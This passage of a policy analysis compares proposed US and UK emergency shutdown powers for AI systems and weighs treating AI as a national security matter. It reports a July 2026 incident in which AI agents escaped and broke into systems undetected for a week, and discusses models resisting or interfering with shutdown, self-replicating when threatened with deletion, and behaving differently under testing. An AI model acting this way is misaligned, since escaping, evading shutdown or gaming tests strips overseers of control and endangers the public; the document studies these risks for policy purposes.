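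4. The department checks this by audit, inspection or other means, and sends Congress a report on the incident and the order.
5. The company has 48 hours after the order to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force. If the secretary does not decide within five days, the request fails.
6. The company has 60 days after the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, to review it.

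A company that used the full 48 hours could wait a week for an answer from the same official who issued the order. The bill doesn't prevent the court from suspending the order sooner, but the D.C. Circuit generally treats an agency's decision as not final for a company that is still asking the agency to reconsider it. A company might therefore have to choose between petitioning the secretary and going straight to court.

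The bill doesn't specify when an order ends or what a company must show before restarting the system. A proportionate order should presumably end when the danger does, but the secretary would decide when the danger had ended. Congress could fix this by giving each order an expiry date.

The department could fine a company up to $20 million a day, but only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. At the maximum rate, a company that earned $500 million a year from its technology, the bill's minimum, would owe a year of that revenue in 25 days. A company that earned $50 billion a year would take in about $137 million a day, so it could pay the fine and keep most of its revenue. The department could also ask the attorney general to seek an injunction, which would be a more serious threat to the largest companies because defying one is contempt of court.

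### New clause 12 and the Lords amendment

Sobel's proposal, printed as UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), would allow but not require ministers to create a shutdown power by regulations. To use that power, a minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise a relevant network and that this posed a catastrophic risk.

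"Reasonable grounds" means that a minister could be mistaken and still act lawfully. The link to AI is also easy to establish because the clause covers both autonomous and "non-autonomous" causes. If a gang used a chatbot to help write ransomware, the chatbot could count as having contributed. The main restriction is therefore that the risk must be catastrophic. Sobel told MPs that this matched the high-impact threshold in the national risk register, the government's public list of possible emergencies, but the clause doesn't mention the register or give any figures.

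The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of a direction and try to arrange a debate in each House. Sobel also said that any operator who received a direction could immediately apply to the High Court, but the wording doesn't quite provide this. It mentions the High Court in connection with separate enforcement powers, such as closing premises or turning off equipment, which officials could use if they suspected an operator of breaching its duty to prepare. The court can award compensation under this procedure, but an operator that promptly obeyed a shutdown direction might have no express right to use it. The operator could still seek ordinary judicial review.

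The same drafting causes a problem for the government, because failing to install shutdown equipment would be an offense but ignoring the shutdown direction might not be. The regulations could deal with both points, though dealing with them in the clause would be safer.

Sobel did not ask for a vote, and Narayan agreed to meet him about it. Lord Clement-Jones later proposed a revised version in the House of Lords, with Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, and Baroness Harding, a Conservative. It would give companies that deploy AI widely the same duties as data centers, with up to two years in prison for breaching them. It would also narrow the gap for unreleased models, because an emergency could involve any AI system "operating from data centres", and the minister could then close the data center. But the revised clause has a new numbering error, because its provision on High Court relief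 refers to the subsection on prison sentences instead of the one on enforcement powers. A court could probably correct such an obvious mistake.

The Lords committee stage began on September 1 and continued on September 3, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025). The committee had moved past Clement-Jones's clause by September 4, since UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) starts at clause 37 and his would come after clause 29. A Grand Committee doesn't vote and can change a bill only if nobody present objects, so the clause had little chance there without the government's support. Peers can propose it again at report stage and vote on it then.

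### Acting before or after the damage

The House bill doesn't require harm for every covered incident, but an incident must have occurred before the secretary can order a shutdown. If engineers found a plan for attacking a power company in a model's written reasoning, and the model had neither hidden the plan nor acted on it, the secretary might have to wait. The bill does tell the department to consider requiring companies to prepare milder measures, such as slowing a model down, for use when there is evidence of a "credible risk", but that doesn't give the secretary the power to order those measures.

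New clause 12 has a similar limit, because it requires an actual compromise. The Civil Contingencies Act and Part 4 allow earlier action. Another of Clement-Jones's amendments would too, by letting AISI suspend a frontier system whose capabilities posed a material risk to essential networks, even if nothing had gone wrong. Kidron's proposal would go further by requiring providers of certain AI services to show, before offering them in Britain, that the services could not evade shutdown or conduct sophisticated attacks on infrastructure. It is hard to see how anyone could prove this about a frontier model, because better testers might find a capability that earlier tests missed.

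Allowing the government to order a shutdown sooner would have made little difference in July 2026, because nobody connected the attack on Hugging Face to OpenAI until it was over. Homeland Security would not have known which company to send the order to. Finding the source a week earlier would have helped much more than a broader legal power.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani et al., 2025), a report from the American policy institute RAND, divides the response to an incident into three stages: detecting it, escalating it to the right people, and containing it. The report recommends that governments and developers prepare for each stage in advance. A shutdown order is part of containment, so a government can use it only after someone has detected the incident.

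Acting on suspicion has a different problem, which is false alarms. Suppose officials examine 1,000 suspicious episodes a year, ten of which would become disasters. They identify nine of the ten but wrongly flag 5 percent of the other 990. They would order about 59 shutdowns, about 50 of them by mistake.

Emergency shutdown orders could be worthwhile even if only about 15 percent of them were correct, as long as each shutdown was short. If a one-day pause costs $50 million and would prevent a disaster costing $5 billion, it is worth ordering whenever the chance of disaster is above 1 percent. A 30-day shutdown at the same daily cost would come to $1.5 billion, so the chance of disaster would have to be above 30 percent.

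A law could allow the government to pause an AI system for perhaps 72 hours on reasonable suspicion, but require a judge to find much stronger evidence before the pause could be extended. Neither the House bill nor new clause 12 does this. The Civil Contingencies Act comes closest because regulations made under it expire automatically, but Parliament, rather than a judge, decides whether to keep them, and the time limits are longer.

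### Foreign models, released weights and hospitals

If a model running on American servers attacked British water companies, new clause 12 would be of little use, because closing British data centers would not stop the attack. The proposed vendor-related directions apply to services from abroad, but they only stop British companies from using a product, which doesn't protect a company from a model it never bought. Ministers could try to block the traffic, but the best remedy would probably be to ask Washington for help. The Kill Switch Act would be more effective here because an order goes to the company that operates the model, wherever its servers are. The Act would not help against a Chinese company with no presence in the United States.

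Relying on Washington also carries a risk, because a US decision could disrupt British public services. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) reports that Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, raised this risk, citing the US government's recent withdrawal of foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. A shutdown order under the House bill could cause similar disruption. Under the bill, Homeland Security must consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules, but American law defines that as infrastructure vital to the United States, so a hospital in Leeds would not count.

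Released weights are harder to control than foreign servers. A trillion-parameter model stored at four bits per parameter takes up about 500 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive. An American order might make a large cloud company stop hosting the model, and British emergency regulations could ban its use, but officials would still have to find the other copies.

Another RAND paper, Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), considers extreme responses to an AI system that has spread around the world. They include damaging electronics with high-altitude nuclear explosions, shutting down the internet, and using specialized AI to hunt the system. None is reliable, and the first two would do enormous damage. If a model's weights are already public, officials would do better to spend the first hours warning likely victims and helping them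 fix the weaknesses the model exploits.

By contrast, officials can easily stop a model that hospitals depend on, but doing so may hurt people. Sobel reminded MPs that a 2024 ransomware attack on Synnovis, which runs blood tests for London hospitals, disrupted more than 11,000 outpatient appointments and cost at least £32.7 million. He was illustrating the harm that cyberattacks do, but a minister who suddenly switched off a similarly important service might cause similar disruption.

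Suppose 200 hospitals use one model to check prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations, and agents based on the same model start breaking into banks. The House bill handles this fairly well. An order has to be proportionate, so the secretary could suspend the accounts running the agents and leave the hospitals' accounts alone. The department must also consider requiring companies to be able to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version of the model. An earlier version would help only if it didn't have the same fault and the hospitals had tested it.

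New clause 12 is less targeted, because it would let a minister close an entire data center that might also hold patients' records. It does not expressly require proportionality, although human rights law usually would. Unlike the House bill, it requires regular emergency exercises, which would be useful for showing which hospitals could manage without the model for a day.

### Abuse, disruption and false confidence

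Opponents of a shutdown power can point to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which one federal judge found illegal retaliation, though another court disagreed about the motive. Under the Kill Switch Act, an administration that disliked a company could search the company's records for some minor loss of control and shut down its main product. The secretary would first have to consult two other officials, but both also work for the president.

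The order would have to be proportionate, Congress would receive a report, and judges could review the decision, but these safeguards would mostly take effect after the company had lost its customers for several days. Early approval by a judge would be a better safeguard. American judges already approve urgent wiretaps in national security cases, sometimes after the surveillance has begun, so the need for speed is not a good reason to leave judges out.

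In Britain, fear of abuse is a weak reason to prefer the government's approach over Sobel's new clause 12. Part 4 doesn't require a catastrophic risk, as Sobel's clause does, and the government's amendments provide less scrutiny. A minister could require a company to keep a vendor-related direction secret. Parliament would receive an annual report with the number of these directions, and the public notice of each one could leave out anything sensitive. Under Sobel's clause, Parliament would receive a report with reasons within a week.

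MPs had already questioned the secrecy of Part 4. On February 10, the Conservative spokesman Ben Spencer asked whether Parliament would have some way to examine directions the government had redacted, and the minister answered "Yes." Spencer raised the exchange again on February 24, after receiving a letter, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026). The bill should specify who can see the full text of redacted directions. A committee whose members have access to secret material would be an obvious choice.

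The objection about disruption is partly a dispute over which costs to count. Sobel expects compliance costs to be minimal, because a handful of data centers would need a small investment in equipment and some already have it. His estimate leaves out the cost of a shutdown to customers, who did nothing wrong. He is right that a major AI-driven attack could cost far more, but that justifies a shutdown only if the shutdown would stop the attack. Requiring compensation would help, because a minister who had to pay for mistakes would have a reason to choose the mildest effective measure. New clause 12 mentions compensation, but the House bill does not. An American company could claim compensation under the Constitution, but the gold mine case suggests that the company might lose.

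The last objection is that a kill switch could lead governments and companies to release riskier models, because they would believe they could always turn them off. Yet a legal power to order a shutdown doesn't guarantee that the shutdown will work. If a model runs in 50 data centers and the command has an independent 99 percent chance of working in each, the chance that it works in all of them is only about 60 percent. A model that had learned about the mechanism might also interfere with it.

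This is a good reason to test the shutdown mechanism, but a poor reason not to have one. Under the House bill, officials would verify a shutdown only after a real order. Officials could instead require each company to shut down part of its live service once a year, when usage is low and without warning the staff who run it, and to report how long the shutdown took and which copies of the system kept running.

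## Arguments for and against treating AI as a matter of national security

When officials treat an AI system as a matter of national security, export controls, defense production orders and the British government's proposed directions to companies become easier to justify. International relations scholars call this step "securitization", meaning that leaders present an issue as a threat so serious that it justifies exceptional measures. The argument for securitizing AI is that some systems could cause harm on the scale of war and only security agencies have the intelligence, secrecy and speed to respond, so the law should class those systems as security threats. The first premise is plausible for future systems, but the second is true of only a few tasks, and legislators could give security agencies those tasks without classing the systems as security threats.

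### Harm on the scale of war

In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a guest commentary for the defense think tank RUSI, former British defense secretary Des Browne argues that superintelligence is a threat on the scale of nuclear war but different in kind. He expects it to improve itself, copy itself and resist shutdown, none of which a nuclear weapon can do.

Browne also recalls that some physicists feared the first nuclear test, in 1945, might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. He says AI scientists can't offer similar reassurance about superintelligence. The lack of reassurance is a good reason to demand evidence of safety before anyone builds a superintelligent system, but it doesn't show how likely a disaster is. The physicists could calculate the risk because they understood the relevant physics,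 and nobody has a comparable theory of how a superintelligent system would behave.

The July 2026 break-ins support Browne's point about agency, because OpenAI's agents chose a victim that no person had given them. Nobody died, so the break-ins are much weaker evidence for his point about scale.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, rejects the premise. It predicts that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did, and that familiar methods such as monitoring and fail-safes will keep it under control. The break-ins are evidence against the second prediction, because OpenAI's monitoring did not raise the alarm until a week after the attack peaked. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that OpenAI applied those methods badly. Their policy advice is more convincing. They warn that restricting powerful AI to a few trusted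 holders would be hard to enforce and would make society depend on those few. They would rather strengthen the defenses of likely targets, whereas security law tends to favor that kind of restriction.

Even if the first premise is true, a high death toll doesn't by itself make something a job for security agencies. The World Health Organization estimated that the COVID-19 pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, more than most wars have caused, yet health agencies led much of the response.

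### Whether only security agencies can respond

Security agencies have some knowledge that other regulators lack. American law keeps much of the information about nuclear weapon design secret, so an ordinary safety regulator couldn't judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a bomb. Intelligence agencies are also the most likely to learn that a foreign government has stolen a model's weights.

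Intelligence agencies have no special advantage in noticing that a domestic company's AI agents have escaped. No published account of the July break-ins credits an intelligence agency with discovering them. Hugging Face, OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute (AISI) all relied on their own monitoring or records, and AISI is part of Britain's science and technology department, not an intelligence agency.

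Civilian regulators can also act quickly. In January 2024, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded about 170 Boeing airliners the day after a panel blew off one in flight. It had clear legal authority to do so and staff who understood aircraft, while no AI regulator in the United States has both the authority and the expertise.

Secrecy can stop criminals from learning about software weaknesses that a model has found, but it can also leave victims exposed. The NSA reportedly kept a flaw in Windows secret for more than five years so that it could use the flaw for spying. After hackers stole and published the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw, other attackers used it in the 2017 WannaCry attack, which disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. An agency that valued a model's hacking ability might have a similar reason to delay a warning. A supporter of the FRONTIER Act, quoted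 by Rep. Trahan's office, said that an escape like OpenAI's "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues in *The Double Black Box* (2025) that when security agencies use AI, legislators and courts struggle to check either the software, which is hard to understand, or the agencies, which are hard to observe. Deeks writes about the agencies' own use of AI, but legislators and courts would face much the same problem if an agency regulated models through secret tests.

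### What the label changes in law

Labeling AI a matter of national security generally gives officials more discretion, though the effect depends on which statute they use. American agencies must normally publish a proposed rule and consider comments before adopting it, but military and foreign affairs functions are exempt. The Export Control Reform Act goes further by exempting most export decisions from the usual procedures and the usual form of court review, although companies can still bring constitutional claims.

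Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, objects to how the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June. He writes that the government was caught by surprise and improvised with powers not designed for frontier AI, without due process for the company. He takes no position on whether the decision was wise. He fears that without a new statute, officials will handle AI case by case in an "increasingly securitized" way, though he does not oppose treating it as a security risk.

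Courts also tend to defer to the government on national security. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that would ban TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it, and gave "substantial respect" to the government's judgment about the danger. Courts do not always defer. Anthropic, for example, partly succeeded in challenging the Pentagon's supply-chain designation. But a company usually has a better chance of overturning an ordinary safety order than one based on national security.

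Classified evidence makes such an order even harder to contest. In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that a Chinese-owned company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence behind an order to sell its wind farms, but not the classified evidence. An AI developer might similarly have to answer a finding without seeing the classified test results behind it. British courts can let a security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, examine secret evidence for the excluded party. But the advocate usually can't discuss that evidence with the client, and may not spot a badly designed test without help from the company's engineers. Judges can sometimes avoid the problem by relying only on the public record, as the Supreme Court did in the TikTok case.

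The public may learn less too, because freedom of information law exempts properly classified material. But ordinary safety laws can also keep information from the public. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a draft bill published for comment, would exempt from freedom of information law all the audit reports that the government receives on frontier developers. The bill has a better rule for companies' published safety plans. A company could remove material to protect national security, but only as far as reasonably necessary, and it would have to describe and justify what it removed.

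Finally, the label may encourage governments to race their rivals. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that claims about an arms race have helped AI companies lower the safety standards for military systems. Browne, like Sobel, instead uses the language of security to argue that no state would gain from such a race.

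The effect therefore depends on which danger leaders have in mind. Suppose a six-month delay would cut a country's chance of losing control of its own system from 10 percent to 5 percent, but raise the chance of a rival building one first from 30 percent to 50 percent. If these are the only effects, the delay is worthwhile only if losing control would be more than four times as bad as losing the race. A government that thinks of AI mainly as a weapon will probably go ahead, while one that shares Browne's view will wait. A law that named loss of control as the threat, without mentioning rivals, would give officials less reason to race.

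### Public safety law as the alternative

California's SB 53 deals with many of the same dangers through published safety plans, incident reports and fines. It gives the state no power to seize or shut down a model. The incident reports are confidential, but the state must publish anonymized summaries starting in 2027.

This approach gives companies more certainty and the public more information, but it can be weak. Bullock points out that Elon Musk's company xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a cursory, general safety plan, and that California has no realistic way to demand a better one. Illinois has gone further by requiring audits, but the developers pay the auditors, and the statute gives the state no explicit power to make detailed rules. Bullock expects auditors to compete by being lenient, with only the possibility of a lawsuit to discourage them.

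The Great American AI Act would have the Commerce Department license auditors and set minimum standards. It would also protect licensed auditors from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, unless their willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. This protection would remove most of the deterrent that remains in Illinois, so the licensing system would have to be very good. Bullock adds that a developer might be able to hire an auditor, hand over its records and then ignore the auditor's recommendations.

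Public safety laws also tend to exempt the state. The EU AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems that people supply or use exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. If a company sells a system to both an intelligence service and hospitals, the system has to comply, but the intelligence service's own use remains exempt. The same fault could therefore lead to a report from a hospital but not from the intelligence service.

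The EU AI Act excludes national security largely because the EU's treaties leave it to the member states. This also helps explain why the act refers to "systemic risk" and "public security" rather than national security. A government probably couldn't exempt a commercial model just by calling it a national security matter. In *Privacy International* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law still applied when Britain made telecoms companies hand over data for national security purposes.

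In the United States, SB 53 and the Great American AI Act contain a similar exemption. Their definitions of catastrophic risk exclude risks from lawful federal government activity. If the Pentagon lawfully used a model in an autonomous weapon, the resulting danger would be left to security law, where outsiders are least able to check it.

### Who should decide

The American proposals would give the main decisions to five different bodies.

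| Body | Proposed in | Expertise | Independence | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Homeland Security | AI Kill Switch Act | Strong on cyber defense and infrastructure, weaker on testing models | Secretary serves at the president's pleasure | Would report each order to Congress |
| Department of Energy | S. 2938 | National laboratories, supercomputers and nuclear weapons | Promotes AI for scientific research | Keeps much of its weapons work secret |
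| Department of Commerce | Great American AI Act and FRONTIER Act | Already tests models, but knows less about secret weapons | Promotes American AI companies | Would make public rules, but the draft keeps audit reports from the public |
| National Security Agency | Executive Order 14409 | Strongest on hacking | Wants hacking tools for its own use | Sets its threshold in secret |
| New Department of Artificial Intelligence | Sanders–Casar bill | Would have to recruit its own | No older mission to protect, but still part of the executive branch | Would depend on its rules |

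None of the agencies that might regulate AI is clearly best at everything, and several would be promoting the technology they judge. The Atomic Energy Commission had the same conflict, since it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress split it up in 1974, largely for that reason. The Energy Department later inherited much of the commission's promotional work, so making it the regulator of AI could repeat the mistake.

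The Commerce Department has a similar conflict. Obernolte and Trahan's draft would require the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to "accelerate the secure innovation and adoption" of AI as well as measure and reduce national security risks. The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, according to a press release republished by Capitol Releases. A dedicated official would help, but the commerce secretary would still be in charge. Bullock reports that the current secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns.

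A new department could avoid these conflicts, but it would need years to hire experts and learn from its mistakes. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer group, says in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) that the draft law is "just words on paper" without federal staff to enforce it.

Dividing the work among agencies is probably the best available arrangement. A civilian regulator, ideally outside the part of Commerce that promotes industry, could set public standards and make the decisions. The NSA and the Energy Department could run classified tests for the regulator and give it written findings, and Homeland Security could warn likely victims. This would use the security agencies' knowledge without letting an agency that wants a dangerous capability decide whether anyone else may have it.

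### Whether the label justifies displacing state laws

The federal government has some advantages over the states in dealing with security risks, because it can gather foreign intelligence, handle classified information and negotiate with other countries. Bullock adds that federal agencies have far more experience making complex technical rules. Some people conclude that the federal government should preempt, or displace, state laws on AI.

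The preemption section of the Great American AI Act gives "national economic significance and international competitiveness" as its justification, not national security. The Act would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". States could still enforce laws of general application and laws about what happens once a model is on the market. Congress can do this under its power over interstate commerce, so it doesn't need a security reason.

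The White House also argues on economic grounds that Congress should preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", while leaving the states some authority, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, similarly calls for a single federal statute on the grounds that a patchwork of state laws is costly and confusing.

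A national security argument would support a much narrower preemption clause than the draft's. Bullock expects courts to look at a state law's effect as well as its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling meat from pigs that couldn't walk, because the ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses, which federal law regulates. By that reasoning, the draft would almost certainly displace a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, as well as the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Congress doesn't need to displace the Texas law to keep frontier models secure.

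Even a strong federal interest in safety doesn't have to exclude the states entirely. In 1983, the Supreme Court held that only the federal government could regulate the safety of nuclear reactors, but it upheld California's pause on building new ones because the state had acted for economic reasons. A year later, in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee*, it allowed punitive damages under state law against a plutonium plant. The draft similarly preserves common law claims. It would also let state attorneys general enforce the new audit rules, but if the US attorney general sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to stop. A reluctant administration could therefore take over a case and pursue it slowly.

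A better compromise would be a federal minimum that states could exceed, with one federal form for incident reports. It would reduce duplicate paperwork without preventing a state from acting on a danger that the federal government had ignored. Companies would still face different rules in different states, but that drawback is easier to accept while the federal rules are untested.

The Great American AI Act remains a discussion draft. Obernolte and Trahan released it on June 4, 2026, and its opponents included labor unions, consumer groups and the conservative congressman Chip Roy, who called preemption a "non-starter". In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the parts that concern Commerce as the FRONTIER Act, with narrower preemption. ARI objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill still preempts state safeguards and gives whistleblowers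 no way to report violations. Eleven AI bills had cleared House committees by September 17, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Senate Democrats, who expect to hold the majority in the next Congress, are already debating how to regulate AI quickly, according to the Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026).

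### Assessing the threat without declaring one

Congress could also pay for research into the danger before deciding how to classify it. Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, proposes this in *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, which would fund research grants and set up a threat assessment program at NIST. The program would develop ways to detect and prevent self-awareness, ambition, self-preservation and self-replication in AI systems. Sherman is concerned with AI that has its own objectives, not with people who misuse AI.

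He exaggerates when he says in his summary that virtually nobody is working on catastrophic risks, since AISI, METR and several AI companies already test for deception and loss of control. But he is right that companies have little commercial reason to look for problems that would delay their products.

The bill's list of dangers needs revision. There is no accepted test for self-awareness, and a system can be dangerous without it. Self-replication is much easier to study. Testers could tell a model that its developer plans to delete it, give it a way to copy its weights, and see whether it does. If it never copied itself in 500 independent trials, they could be 95 percent confident that it would do so in fewer than about 0.6 percent of similar cases. That result is useful but not very reassuring for a model that might face a million such situations. It also assumes that the model behaves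 the same way whether or not it detects that it is being tested.

Sherman's approach has few of the legal effects of a security label. It would not justify secret evidence or restrict anyone's products. The program could also show that a feared danger was small. It would cost little. Sherman mentions "a few million" dollars, while the Great American AI Act would authorize $100 million a year for the Commerce Department's center.

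The main drawback is that NIST might depend on companies to volunteer their models. Browne makes the same criticism of AISI, which can test a company's models only if the company agrees. A stronger version of the bill would require large developers to give testers access to their most capable models, including unreleased ones. NIST could then publish a yearly assessment that listed the systems it had tested, described the evidence for each danger and stated how uncertain it was. Details that would help an attacker could go in a classified annex.

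Someone in Congress would have to read the annex. In a letter released in November 2026, Senator Hickenlooper proposed a select committee on AI (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). If its members had security clearances, they could compare the secret evidence with officials' public statements. Congress could also require that any later decision to label a system a security threat cite the latest assessment and expire after a year unless new evidence supported it.
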